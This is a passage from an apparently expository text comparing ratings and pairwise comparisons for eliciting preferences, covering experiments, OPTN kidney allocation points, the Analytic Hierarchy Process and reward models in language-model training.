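| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparing was more accurate and faster on all seven tasks. For distances between cities, the numbers put the items in the right order hardly more often than a coin toss would. The theoretical argument fails because it assumes that people compare two things by first giving each a number, and they evidently don't. (The times are less conclusive. They are for whole tasks, and people who judge items in pairs may have fewer answers to give.)

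The last two tasks have no right answers, so their error figures measure how often people disagreed with one another. These tasks come closest to measuring preferences, and comparing did only slightly better than scoring on them. Some of the disagreement may reflect differences in taste rather than error, since two people can like different taglines. The experiment is therefore better evidence about judging facts than about expressing preferences.

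### When each method wins

Fewer errors per answer do not settle the matter, because a comparison has only two possible answers and a rating can have a hundred. Shah and colleagues therefore worked out how accurately each method recovers the items' true values. In their model, a rating is the item's true value plus random noise with standard deviation σ_c. A comparison follows Thurstone's model, and σ_o is the standard deviation of the noise in the difference between the two values. With n ratings spread evenly over d items, the average squared error of the best estimates, in the worst case, is

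dσ_c² / n.

For n comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, it lies between

0.0008κ × dσ_o² / n and (5/κ²) × dσ_o² / n,

where κ is at most 1/4 and gets smaller as the items' true values get further apart relative to the noise. Both errors shrink with more answers and grow with more items at the same rate. Which method is better therefore depends on the noise in each kind of answer, however many items or answers there are.

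The two limits for comparisons are so far apart that the theorem rarely settles which method is better. Comparing is certain to do better only if σ_c is at least nine times σ_o, and rating is certain to do better only if σ_c is less than about a seventieth of σ_o. Shah and colleagues advise measuring the noise in each method by trying both on a few items with known true values. That works for circles and cities, but nobody has a list of flats with the tenant's true values. Repeating questions would reveal random noise but not a steady bias.

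The researchers also tested the two methods directly against each other on three of the tasks. They drew five people at random from each group, estimated the items' values from their answers, and repeated this 100 times. With the true values scaled to run from −1 to 1, the average squared error for distances was 0.168 from comparisons and 0.330 from numbers. For spelling mistakes the errors were nearly equal (0.358 and 0.350), and for piano notes the difference was small compared with the variation between draws. Comparisons ordered the items more accurately on all three tasks. Five people counting spelling mistakes also took as much time as 18 people comparing, so comparisons would probably have had the lower error on that task too if the groups had been matched on total working time instead of number of people.

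Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) report in *The Benefits of Diversity* that most published studies favour comparisons. They know of only one that argues the opposite, by Wang and Shah in 2019. They propose using both methods. Their model treats a rating as a comparison between the item and an imaginary neutral item, whose position it estimates from the data, so both kinds of answer inform the same scores. In simulations with a fixed budget, the mixture beat either method alone when the order of the best items mattered most and the program concentrated its comparisons on them. Ratings are quick but tend to bunch at the top of the scale. The tenant could rate all 72 flats roughly and then compare only the best ten, though the simulations can't show how real tenants would answer.

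### Lives and millions

With preferences, the two methods can also give systematically different results. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, studied the prominence effect. People rely mainly on the attribute they consider most important when they choose between options, but pay more attention to the other attributes when they have to supply a number that makes two options equally good.

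In one example, highway safety program X saves 100 lives and costs $55 million, while program Y saves 30 lives and costs $12 million. Most people who chose between them picked X. Similar people who instead had to say how many lives X would need to save to be as attractive as Y usually gave a number above 100, which implies that they preferred Y.

X saves 70 more lives than Y for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 a life. If each life counts equally, choosing X implies valuing a life at more than that. Someone who says that X would have to save 130 lives is asking for 100 extra lives for the same $43 million, which values a life at $430,000. No single exchange rate between lives and money fits both answers.

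One explanation is that people choose by methods that are easy to explain and justify to themselves and others, as Slovic had already concluded in *Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives*. Picking the program that saves more lives is easier to justify than an exchange rate.

The effect could easily change the tenant's score. If rent matters most to the tenant, a model fitted to choices will give rent more weight than a score built from questions such as "What rent would make these two flats equally good?" Testing both on held-back choices would favour the fitted model, because those choices lean towards rent in the same way as the ones used for fitting.

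### People who corrected their own lists

Baron and Ubel suspected that the prominence effect had contributed to the rejection of Oregon's first list. In their first experiment, 70 people recruited on the web rated 16 treatments, from a bandage for a sprained ankle to a liver transplant, on how much good each did. They used a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 was as good as preventing a death at no cost. Each treatment appeared once without a cost and three times with different costs. Higher costs lowered the ratings only slightly, by about 2.5 points for a tenfold increase.

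A program then ranked the treatments by each person's ratings that included the middle cost and, with the costs still on the screen, asked which treatments were too high or too low. Twenty-three people changed nothing. The other 47 tended to move expensive treatments up, with an average correlation of 0.11 between a treatment's cost and its move. They also tended to move up treatments they had rated as more beneficial when no cost was shown. The prominence effect predicts both tendencies, but they were weak.

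The second experiment, with 66 people, tested whether the ratings themselves were distorted. Before half of the ratings, people said whether the treatment did more or less than half as much good as preventing a death. This question lowered the ratings that followed. When people later revised a list based on their ordinary ratings, they tended to move it towards the ratings they had given after the extra question. So some of the revisions probably corrected earlier mistakes.

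In the third experiment, people rated only the benefits, and the program divided by cost, as Oregon's formula had done. They also answered person trade-off questions, which compare groups of patients and which some researchers had proposed for setting priorities. For each treatment, they said how many lives saved would be as attractive as giving 100 people the treatment. The lists based on these answers were no more acceptable than those based on ratings. Among the 54 people who seemed to understand the trade-off questions, the average correlation between cost and upward moves was 0.43 for the trade-off lists and 0.40 for the rating lists. Baron and Ubel repeated the experiment with the number of patients at the start of each line, such as "1000 cases" of a hearing aid, and the correlations were similar.

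Baron and Ubel conclude that people who look at a list tend to ignore cost, but they could not explain why people made so many more changes in the third experiment (6.4 on average) than in the first (2.4). The way the lists were calculated may be the reason. An appendicitis operation cost $10,000 and a bandage $50, so even someone who rated the operation 100 and the bandage 1 would see the bandage ranked first, with 0.02 points per dollar against 0.01 for the operation. With whole-number ratings, people could put the operation first only by saying that the bandage did no good at all. Someone who moved the operation up may have been correcting a scale too coarse for minor benefits rather than ignoring cost. The first experiment doesn't have this problem, because its lists came directly from ratings that included cost, and it found only a small effect.

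An earlier study, *Individual Utilities Are Inconsistent with Rationing Choices* (Ubel, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1996), compared people's valuations of health with their choices about whom to treat. In the first survey, economics students valued three states of health by rating them on a scale, choosing between gambles, or trading length of life against health. In the second, they chose which patients should get treatment, from pairs made up of those three conditions and acutely fatal appendicitis. Their choices did not match their valuations.

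The two surveys dealt with different questions, as did Oregon's ratings and its ranking, so the mismatch doesn't show that either set of answers was wrong. The study is stronger evidence against using the answers to one question to settle the other than against ratings themselves.

### Two models for each person

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) report the fullest test with people who had a stake in the result in *WeBuildAI*. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity that collects surplus food from shops and other donors and decides which local organisation, such as a shelter or food pantry, gets each donation. The charity wanted a program to recommend recipients. Its staff, donors, recipient organisations and volunteer drivers all helped set the program's priorities, and 15 participants completed every stage.

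Participants first spent an hour choosing between possible recipients in 40 to 50 random pairs, thinking aloud. The recipients differed on attributes such as travel time, the number of people served, local poverty and the time since the last donation. The researchers fitted a Thurstone model with additive weights to each person's choices. In a second session of about an hour, participants wrote a points score for the same attributes, tried it on three to five pairs and adjusted it. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their first model.

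In the third session, each person saw both models as graphs, without being told which was which. A researcher went through with them how often each model had predicted their answers to 50 new comparisons, and every case where the models disagreed with each other or with the person. Ten of the 15 people then chose the model learned from comparisons, and five chose the one based on their own points.

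For the 14 people with complete data, the learned models predicted an average of 83% of the new answers, and the points predicted 78%. The learned model did better for ten people, worse for three and equally well for one. These results favour comparisons less than they seem to. The test consisted of comparisons, and participants knew the scores when they chose between the models. For many of them, the learned model was the more recent one, so it reflected what they had worked out while writing points. If all 15 had chosen by tossing a coin, at least ten would have ended up with the learned model 15% of the time.

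Some participants who chose the learned model liked its gradual weights, because their own points often jumped from one step to the next. Four of the five who chose their own points said these were better at including what mattered and leaving out what didn't. For example, a learned model might have given steadily more weight to larger organisations when the participant didn't want that.

The fifth, who ran a shelter and food pantry, chose a points score over a learned model, even though the score predicted 76% of his answers and the model predicted 90%. He thought a policy should follow from principles, and he didn't trust his own case-by-case answers, so he blamed those answers when they didn't match the score.

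The two methods also led people to think about different things. Many participants found the comparisons emotional because they pictured real organisations, and one said writing points felt "robotic". A member of the charity's staff gave more weight to poverty and income when writing points, and to travel time when comparing. She called the points more idealistic but chose the learned model, because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

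Using both methods helped people notice contradictions in their answers. One volunteer had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones, but decided while writing a points score that size shouldn't matter, then used the new comparisons to check that rule. A model fitted only to the first answers would have averaged the two tendencies, without showing that the volunteer would reject both.

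### Overall ratings and the ratings of the parts

Ratings can also conflict within scoring, when people rate an option's attributes and then the option as a whole. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) study how the attribute ratings relate to the overall rating. They assume only that a better rating on one attribute never lowers the overall rating, not that the score is additive. This allows thresholds and most interactions, but not the tenant's dislike of a higher floor without a lift.

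Weighted sums are much more restrictive. Suppose a reviewer rates papers on two attributes and prefers a paper with ratings of 1 and 2 to one with 2 and 1. In a weighted sum, the second attribute must then have the larger weight, so a paper with 2 and 3 must beat one with 3 and 2. A real reviewer might disagree, perhaps because the first attribute starts to matter only once it reaches 3. Kitch and Shah prove that for some preferences, even additive scores with curves and certain interaction terms have a large error no matter how much data an analyst has. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that such preferences are common.

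Their alternative method can fit anything from a weighted sum to a separate value for every combination of ratings, and it uses held-back data to decide how far to move from the sum. Learning complicated preferences takes a lot of data because there are so many bins. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the guaranteed limit on the method's error falls as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of reviews and d is the number of attributes. Halving that limit takes 8 times as many reviews with three attributes and 64 times as many with six.

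On Tripadvisor, travellers rate hotels overall and on value, rooms, location, cleanliness, service and sleep quality. Kitch and Shah fitted both kinds of model to several sets of these reviews, each with at least 197,031. Compared with a weighted sum, their method removed up to 69% of the error that a better model could remove. But most of the error came from people giving different overall ratings to the same combination of stars, so their method predicted individual travellers' ratings only modestly better. A weighted sum may therefore predict ratings almost as well but describe less accurately what travellers care about.

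Reviewers for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rate each paper's soundness, presentation and contribution and then give it an overall score. In 2026, the contribution rating was by far the best predictor of the overall score. Kitch and Shah replaced each overall score with the one that reviewers in general would give for the same three ratings. Under a simplified model of how the conference accepts papers, this changed nearly 16% of the decisions.

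Kitch and Shah call the difference between the two scores commensuration bias, and they think it is unfair for a paper's outcome to depend on how its particular reviewers weigh the attributes. But a reviewer may also give a low overall score because of a serious problem that none of the three ratings covers. The data can't distinguish these cases, so the 16% is better evidence that the choice of method matters than that the overall scores were wrong. Kitch and Shah suggest using the differences to flag reviews for a second look, which doesn't require assuming that either score is right.

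### Which answer is the true preference?

The argument for trusting choices is that they resemble the decisions a preference function will be used to make. A health commission, for example, has to rank treatments but never has to rate a condition such as a cyst from 0 to 100. People also make fewer errors when they compare, at least about facts. And if everyone objects to a ranking when they see it, the fact that it follows from their earlier ratings is a poor defence.

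Baron and Ubel disagree, because people making choices can ignore attributes that they would consider important if they had to think about them, and cost is easy to ignore when somebody else pays. They advise people who doubt a priority list to repeat the procedure that produced it, with more checks, instead of moving treatments by intuition. That advice is sound when the list's inputs are good. But their second experiment suggests that people's revisions partly correct distorted ratings, so refusing all manual changes would preserve those distortions.

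*Decision under Conflict*, a 1989 technical report on judgment and choice, also supports the view that people construct their preferences while answering. If they do, neither answer has to be the true one. This would explain why the charity's staff member cared more about poverty in one session and more about travel time in another without being careless in either.

Even if people had no preference before they were asked, they can still decide which of their answers to keep. Suppose someone chose program X but also said that it would have to save 130 lives. An analyst can point out that the two answers imply different values for a life, and the person may then withdraw one. That decision will also depend on how the analyst presents the conflict, but at least the person makes it with both answers in view. If they keep both, no preference function can represent both answers.

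## Priority points for kidney patients: set by committee and derived from comparisons

When a kidney becomes available, someone has to choose which patient gets it, even if people give conflicting answers about who should. In the United States, a committee has set priority points for patients, and researchers have tried to replace the committee's weights with scores fitted to pairwise comparisons.

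### A points table for swapping donors

A person who needs a kidney may have a relative who is willing to give one but is incompatible. In paired donation, two or three such pairs swap donors. A volunteer who gives a kidney to a stranger can also start a chain, in which each patient's own donor gives to the next patient. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US rules for allocating organs, has a national programme for these swaps and chains. Its software finds possible matches between donors and patients, gives each match points, and picks the set of swaps and chains with the highest total. OPTN's *Revising Priority Points in Kidney Paired Donation Program* (2019) lists the points that took effect on 24 October 2019.

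| Feature of the match | Points |
|---|---|
| Any match | 100 |
| Each day since the patient registered | 0.07 |
| Patient's blood type | O 100, B 50, A 25, AB 0 |
| Blood type of the patient's own donor | O 0, B 100, A 250, AB 500 |
| Patient's CPRA | 0 below 20, then rising in steps: 125 at 80–84, 300 at 90–94, 500 at 95, 700 at 96, 1,250 at 98, 2,000 at 100 |
| Patient once gave an organ | 150 |
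| Patient was under 18 at registration | 100 |
| One hospital registered both patient and donor | 75 |
| Earlier compatibility test between the two was acceptable | 75 |
| Closest kind of tissue match | 10 |
| Patient's own donor gave a kidney but the patient never received one | 1,000,000 |

CPRA, short for calculated panel reactive antibody, is the percentage of donors whose kidneys are incompatible with the patient's immune system.

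Imagine a patient with type O blood and a CPRA of 96 who registered 200 days ago and whose own donor has type A blood. A match with a donor from another hospital gets

100 + 14 + 100 + 250 + 700 = 1,164 points.

A second patient registered on the same day, has type A blood and a CPRA of 10, and brings a donor with type O blood. A match for this patient gets 100 + 14 + 25 = 139 points. The software would therefore give up eight matches like the second to make one like the first. The previous table gave the two matches 239 and 114 points, so the software would have given up only two. The points imply this trade-off between patients, but no single row of the table shows it.

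The software adds up points over many matches, so the 100 base points for each match favour finding more matches. By contrast, adding 100 points to every flat would not change the tenant's ranking.

Without waiting time, the table covers 17,408 bins, formed from 4 × 4 combinations of blood types, 17 bands of CPRA and six yes-or-no attributes. Because the points for each attribute are added together, the committee had to choose only 28 numbers to score all these bins.

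### Why the committee changed the points

The kidney committee proposed the new points in 2015, and OPTN's board approved them that December. Woodbury and Stewart explain the reasons in *Revising Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program Priority Points*. The old table gave 125 points to every patient with a CPRA of at least 80, although a patient at 80 can accept kidneys from about 20% of donors and a patient at 98 from about 2%. By June 2015, 56% of the patients in the programme qualified for these points.

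The old table also ignored blood type. Some patients who could have accepted many kidneys rarely got an offer, because their donors' kidneys suited few other patients. As easy-to-match pairs left the pool and hard-to-match pairs stayed, everyone's chances got worse. Hospitals added to the problem by keeping their easy-to-match pairs for internal swaps.

Before the committee chose the new points, its analysts reran the software on 136 past match runs under 24 different scoring schemes. The steeper CPRA scale raised the number of matches from 22 to 35 for patients with a CPRA of 100, and from 31 to 39 for those at 99. The total number of matches fell from 856 to 844. The count of matches for children fell by more than half, mainly because the old points had matched the same child in four separate runs.

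The exact values made little difference. Giving patients with a CPRA of 100 either 1,000 points or more than 10,000, instead of 2,000, produced nearly the same matches. Removing the 200 points for the closest tissue match led to only three fewer such matches, so the committee cut the award to 10 points, enough to break a tie. Points can't make a donor compatible, so they matter only when the software has more than one good set of matches to choose from, which is rare for the patients who are hardest to match.

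Some changes did involve a clear tradeoff. Awarding enough points to guarantee every possible match within one hospital would have doubled the share of such matches but reduced the total number of matches by 4.3%. The committee settled on 75 points for a match within one hospital.

Stanford's hospital omitted this kind of check with its vaccine formula. But rerunning past pools can't show how the pool would change once more of the hard-to-match pairs had left. Booker, Leishman and colleagues (2021), in *An Early Look at the OPTN Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program*, compared the first four and a half months with the same months a year earlier. The match rate for patients with a CPRA of 98 or more went from 0.52% to 0.56%, and none of the changes they tested was statistically significant. The reruns had predicted only a small benefit, and the period was too short to reveal one.

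### Two unusual cases

The million points go to a patient whose own donor has already given a kidney to someone else, but whose promised kidney never arrives. By June 2015 this had not happened in the OPTN programme, though it had in others. A million points effectively gives the patient absolute priority. All the other rows together can give a match at most 3,110 points before waiting time is counted, and about 260 patients took part in each run in 2015, so even if all of them were matched with the maximum score, the total would be only 808,600.

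The other case needed a technical correction in October 2019. The table covered thousands of bins but did not say which donor's blood type should count when a patient had several willing donors. A patient with one type O donor and one type AB donor fitted both the row worth 0 and the row worth 500. The corrected rule uses whichever donor earns the fewest points, here 0, because a patient with a choice of donors is easier to match. The software already worked this way, so the correction changed the written policy but not the matches.

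### Scores from 8,092 choices

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman and colleagues describe such committee weights as ad hoc and try to derive weights from people's judgments instead. They began by asking 100 people online to name four attributes of patients that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age got 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, health affected by behaviour got 53 and 5, and other aspects of health got 44 and 9. Having dependents came fourth, with 18 in favour, so the researchers kept the first three. The instructions had used age as an example, which probably raised its count.

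Each attribute then got two levels. Patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before their diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. These levels combine into eight profiles, which form 28 pairs, and 289 other people judged every pair. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model with a separate score for each profile.

| Age | Drinking | Other illness | Comparisons won | Fitted score |
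|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | rare | none | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | rare | skin cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | heavy | none | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | rare | none | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | heavy | skin cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | rare | skin cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | heavy | none | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | heavy | skin cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

In this version of the model, a profile's chance of winning is its score divided by the sum of the two scores. The first profile should therefore beat the second 81% of the time (1/(1 + 0.236) = 0.81).

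Freedman and colleagues also fitted a model with one number per attribute, but the published table seems to assign its scores to the wrong profiles. In this model, the effects of the attributes multiply. The two 30-year-olds with only one problem score 0.291 and 0.132, so the 30-year-old with both should score 0.291 × 0.132 = 0.038. The table gives that patient 0.089, and gives 0.038 to the 70-year-old with neither problem. Sorting the eight scores from highest to lowest and assigning them to the profiles in the order above makes all the multiplications work. The model's three numbers then produce the same ranking as eight separate scores. The error did not affect the rest of the study, which used the separate scores.

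### Using the scores only to break ties

The matching software runs twice. The first run finds the largest possible number of transplants, ignoring the profiles. The second chooses, among the solutions with that many transplants, the one whose patients have the highest total score. Suppose two type B patients each have a type A donor, and the only pair they can swap with is a type A patient with a type B donor. Only one of the two can get a kidney, and it goes to the one with the higher score.

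The researchers imposed this rule because nobody in the survey had chosen between, say, two patients of one kind and three of another. OPTN's points don't follow this rule, so one hard match can outweigh eight easy ones.

In simulations of five years of daily matching, about 62% of pairs were matched with or without the scores. With the scores, pairs with the most favoured profile were matched nearly twice as often as those with the least favoured. The scores had little effect on match rates except among pairs that are hard to match by blood type, where the patient has type O or the donor has type AB.

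The researchers then replaced the fitted scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order: 1, 0.999, 0.998, down to 0.993. The matches hardly changed. Only the order matters when the software breaks a tie between two patients, but the values can matter when it chooses between two groups. For example, the fitted scores rank a pair of patients with the first and last profiles (1.003) above two patients with the second profile (0.472), while the evenly spaced scores rank the second pair higher (1.998 to 1.993). Such conflicts were evidently too rare to affect the results much.

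This finding depends on using the scores only to break ties. If the software could give up transplants to raise the total score, the fitted scores would let one patient with the first profile outweigh four with the second, while the evenly spaced scores would never let one patient outweigh two. Freedman and colleagues warn that a fourfold score does not make a patient four times as important to save, since it reflects only how often people chose one profile over another.

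They also advise against using their scores for real patients. Their respondents were not a representative sample and had no expert advice, for instance on the prognosis for skin cancer in remission. A real policy would need to cover more than two ages and allow for people who change their answers to such dilemmas from one day to the next.

### Sampling from people who disagree

A single score always ranks the first profile above the third, although some respondents chose the third. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) used the same answers to estimate how the weights on the three attributes vary across people, assuming they follow a bell curve. Whenever a new pair joins the pool, the software draws a random set of weights from this distribution and uses them to score every patient who could receive the kidney from that pair's donor. As before, the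 scores only break ties.

Each draw ranks the eight profiles from 1, the most preferred, to 8. Over 50 simulated runs, the average rank of the patients who received kidneys had a median of 3.24, compared with 3.66 with the single score and 4.06 when the software treated all patients alike. The share of patients matched stayed at about 62%.

The comparison is biased towards the new method because it measures success by the same random rankings that this method, unlike the other two, used to choose patients. Under the new method, patients with unpopular profiles get a kidney more often than under the single score, and those with popular profiles get one less often, because a randomly drawn ranking sometimes reflects a minority's view. The average rank does not measure whether this is fairer than always following the majority, which is a moral question.

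### Experts state the goal and data supply the weights

OPTN's committee considered a third approach in 2015. In Dickerson and Sandholm's *FutureMatch* (2015), experts choose only a broad goal, such as making transplanted kidneys last as long as possible. The system uses records of all US transplants from living donors since 1987 to estimate how good each possible match would be. It also estimates how valuable each kind of pair is likely to be later, so it can keep a useful donor for a future swap. It allows for the chance that a planned transplant falls through, and turns these estimates into weights for the matching software.

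On data from a real exchange, this method did better on the chosen goal. Even when that goal included fairness to particular groups, the method produced more efficient matches than software that optimized for efficiency alone without accounting for the future.

The committee's table mixes value judgments with forecasts, which this method keeps separate. The 150 points for a patient who once donated an organ reflect a view about what such people deserve, and no record of past transplants could show that 150 is right. The 500 points for a patient whose own donor has type AB blood depend partly on a forecast, because normally only type AB patients can use that donor's kidney. People are poor at such forecasts, and asking them to compare patients would not help. But data can't determine how much efficiency to give up for fairness, so someone still has to decide that and include it in the goal.

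The committee postponed the idea. According to Woodbury and Stewart, it needed more time to weigh the benefits and drawbacks, and to work out how to explain to patients, in a written policy, where they stood.

### One score for kidneys from deceased donors

Most of the rules for kidneys from people who have died put patients into ranked classes. Nobody in a lower class can come ahead of anyone in a higher one, however long they have waited, which is the same defect as in Oregon's strict order of categories. Larkin and White (2022), in *Update on Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata*, describe OPTN's plan to replace the classes with a composite allocation score:

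score = sum over attributes of (weight × rating × donor modifier).

The rating runs from 0 to 1 for most attributes. For distance, it is 1 within 50 nautical miles of the donor's hospital, 0.85 at 250 miles and 0.25 at 500. For waiting time, it reaches 1 at ten years and keeps rising, so 15 years earns 1.5.

The donor modifier lets an attribute's weight depend on the kidney. Someone whose kidneys fail after a liver transplant gets extra priority, but the modifier is 0 for the best fifth of kidneys and 1 for the rest. Another interaction matches long-lasting kidneys to patients with long life expectancies. Let E be the patient's percentile for expected survival and K the kidney's percentile for quality, with low numbers better for both. The rating is

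0.5 + 2(E/100 − 0.5)(K/100 − 0.5).

A patient with E = 10 gets 0.82 for a kidney with K = 10 but 0.18 for one with K = 90. For a patient with E = 90, the two ratings are reversed. Adding separate points for the patient and the kidney could not produce this reversal. But for any one kidney, K is the same for every patient, so the score is a sum of each patient's points, with weights that depend on the kidney.

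### Weights from comparing attributes

To help choose the weights, OPTN used the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. People compare attributes in pairs and say how much more important one is, from 1 for equal to 9 for extremely. Suppose someone rates urgency 3 times as important as waiting time, waiting time 2 times as important as distance, and urgency 4 times as important as distance. The first two answers imply 6 for the last comparison, so the answers conflict slightly. With three attributes, the method multiplies each one's three ratios, counting 1 for its comparison with itself, and takes the cube root:

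- urgency: ∛(1 × 3 × 4) = 2.29
- waiting time: ∛(1/3 × 1 × 2) = 0.87
- distance: ∛(1/4 × 1/2 × 1) = 0.50

Dividing by the total gives weights of 0.625, 0.238 and 0.137. With more attributes, Saaty's method calculates the weights from the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios. Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, it takes strength directly from what people say, so it needs no repeated choices but relies on people's ability to judge ratios.

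*Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports the answers of 431 participants, 65% of whom worked at transplant hospitals and 10% of whom were patients or connected to them. They compared eight attributes in all 28 pairs. The exercise represented each attribute by a patient at its extreme, such as one who had waited 10 to 15 years, and asked participants to assume that the two patients in each pair were otherwise identical. These descriptions give everyone roughly the same range in mind for each attribute, as in swing weighting.

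One pair, children against past living donors, came out evenly split. The overall preferences in the other 27 contain no cycles and give this order:

1. patients about to lose access to dialysis
2. patients who are extremely hard to match
3. children and past living donors, tied
4. patients likely to live long with the kidney
5. patients who have waited 10 to 15 years
6. patients whose kidneys failed after a liver transplant
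7. patients very near the donor's hospital

Larkin and White describe one version of the score as closest to these answers. It gave transplant outcomes and distance 10% of the weight each. The committee also asked analysts to simulate versions with 40% for outcomes and 30% for distance. It treated the survey as guidance and did not promise to adopt its weights.

Caution was justified. In one set of results, six groups of participants had equal weight, so that hospital staff would not dominate. But only about 1% of participants were in the general public group, so about four people had as much weight as about 280 hospital professionals.

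The questions also didn't specify the quality of the donated kidney. On the pair that split participants evenly, one participant would have put children first for the best fifth of kidneys and past living donors first for most others. Several said that distance should matter more for poorer kidneys, which tolerate long journeys less well. Averaging such answers gives each attribute a single weight for all kidneys, so the donor modifiers have to adjust the weights for kidney quality.

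### The rank-reversal objection

The best-known criticism of Saaty's method concerns its full version, which also compares the options in pairs and divides each attribute's credit among them. In 1983 Valerie Belton and Tony Gear showed that adding a copy of one option can reverse the order of two existing options. To apply their numbers to flats, suppose flats K, L and M have merits in the ratio 1:9:1 on one attribute, 9:1:1 on a second and 8:9:1 on a third, and the attributes have equal weight. Flat L comes first, with 0.47 of the credit to K's 0.45. If a flat identical to L is added, it takes a share of the credit on the attributes where L is strong. L then falls to 0.29 and K only to 0.37, so K comes first even though neither flat has changed.

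Saaty and his supporters replied that such a reversal can be reasonable, since people may value something less once it is no longer rare. It is hard to see why a second identical flat should make the tenant prefer K, though the argument may hold for goods such as hats. Saaty and his supporters also offered a version that divides each option's merit by the best option's merit instead of by the total. L then scores 2.11 and K 2.00, with or without the copy. Adding an option that is the new best on some attribute can still change the order.

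The planned kidney score avoids the problem. It uses Saaty's method only to help set weights for attributes, and rates each patient on a scale fixed in advance, so adding a patient to the list can't change the order of two others.

### Where the two scores stand

Donor lungs have been allocated by a composite score since 2023. OPTN's board changed the score by emergency action, and by February 2026 it was putting the change into effect, with public comment to follow within six months (OPTN 2026). That month, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and other patient groups wrote to ask for clarification of the recent changes. HRSA (2026), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, has since announced that the changes are in force.

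The kidney score is not in use. In July 2025 HRSA halted all new work on composite scores until the network had dealt with allocation out of sequence, in which the organisations that place organs skip patients on the ranked list. The minutes published by OPTN (2025) record one committee member's disappointment at the halt. But even a well-chosen score cannot determine who gets a kidney if those organisations do not follow the ranking.

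In January, officials were reviewing three draft remedies, including a faster procedure for hard-to-place kidneys, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026). OPTN (2026) reported that in March the group responsible was starting to plan how to carry out its proposals and expected to give recommendations and timelines in April. The ranked classes remain in place until HRSA lifts the pause.

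## Comparisons and rubrics in training language models

OPTN's committee could give points to any possible match because hospitals record the same few facts about every patient. Developers who train a language model have no such list of attributes. An answer about chest pain may be good because it tells the user to call an ambulance, and an answer about a sonnet because it gets the rhyme scheme right. According to *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for grading answers in the 5,000 conversations of HealthBench, a test for medical chatbots. If each criterion were a separate yes-or-no attribute, an additive score would need 48,000 numbers and a full table would have 2⁴⁸⁰⁰⁰ bins, even though the criteria cover only medical conversations.

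Nobody can write a points score for text, because nobody can list the attributes it would need to score. Comparisons avoid this problem, since a person can choose the better of two poems without saying what makes it better. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, adds that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write one as good themselves.

### From choices to a reward model

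In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip was better. After about 900 answers, which took people less than an hour, the robot could do backflips. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for backflips by hand. The robot they trained with it could do backflips too, but they thought it did them less elegantly. They didn't measure this, but it is plausible, because people recognise elegance easily and would struggle to score it.

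OpenAI later applied the method to text, and in 2022 used it to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The procedure has three steps:

1. Collect choices. Labellers see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, following the developer's instructions. Some developers also ask how much better it is, but according to Lambert almost everyone reduces the replies to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.
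2. Train a reward model. The developer takes a language model, removes the part that predicts the next word, and adds a layer that outputs one number for a whole answer. Training adjusts the model until chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones.
3. Train the language model. It writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

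The second step uses the Bradley-Terry model to convert the gap between the two scores into P, the probability of the labeller's choice, and training minimises −ln P. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that each pair moves the scores in proportion to 1 − P. This is 0.88 when the labeller's choice scores 2 points lower than the other option, 0.5 when the scores are tied, and 0.12 when the labeller's choice scores 2 points higher.

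For the third step, many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The language model writes several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every answer gets the same reward, that prompt provides no training signal. Another method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the choices.

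### What one number hides

A reward model doesn't need a list of attributes, because it learns from the text which features, and which interactions between them, predict people's choices. But it needs a lot of data. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Rubric System* that the open reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on 26 million pairs.

A reward model's single score covers helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length. Lambert adds that it also reflects the labellers' culture and the design of the screen they used. Nobody states how much of one quality makes up for a lack of another. Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 to an answer's score for each extra paragraph and subtracts 0.9 for a wrong dose. Four extra paragraphs then outweigh a wrong dose, although no labeller or developer chose that rate. The tenant could find an implied trade-off by comparing two weights, but a reward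 model has no separate weight for length, so a developer has to edit answers one feature at a time and see how the score changes.

RM-Bench tests for this problem with pairs in which the better answer may be shorter or more plainly formatted. In results collected by Jia and colleagues, eight older open reward models picked the better answer only 68–74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Two versions of Skywork-Reward-V2 reached 83% and 93%. Reward models can therefore learn to pick the better answer regardless of style, but a developer can't assume that a particular model does so.

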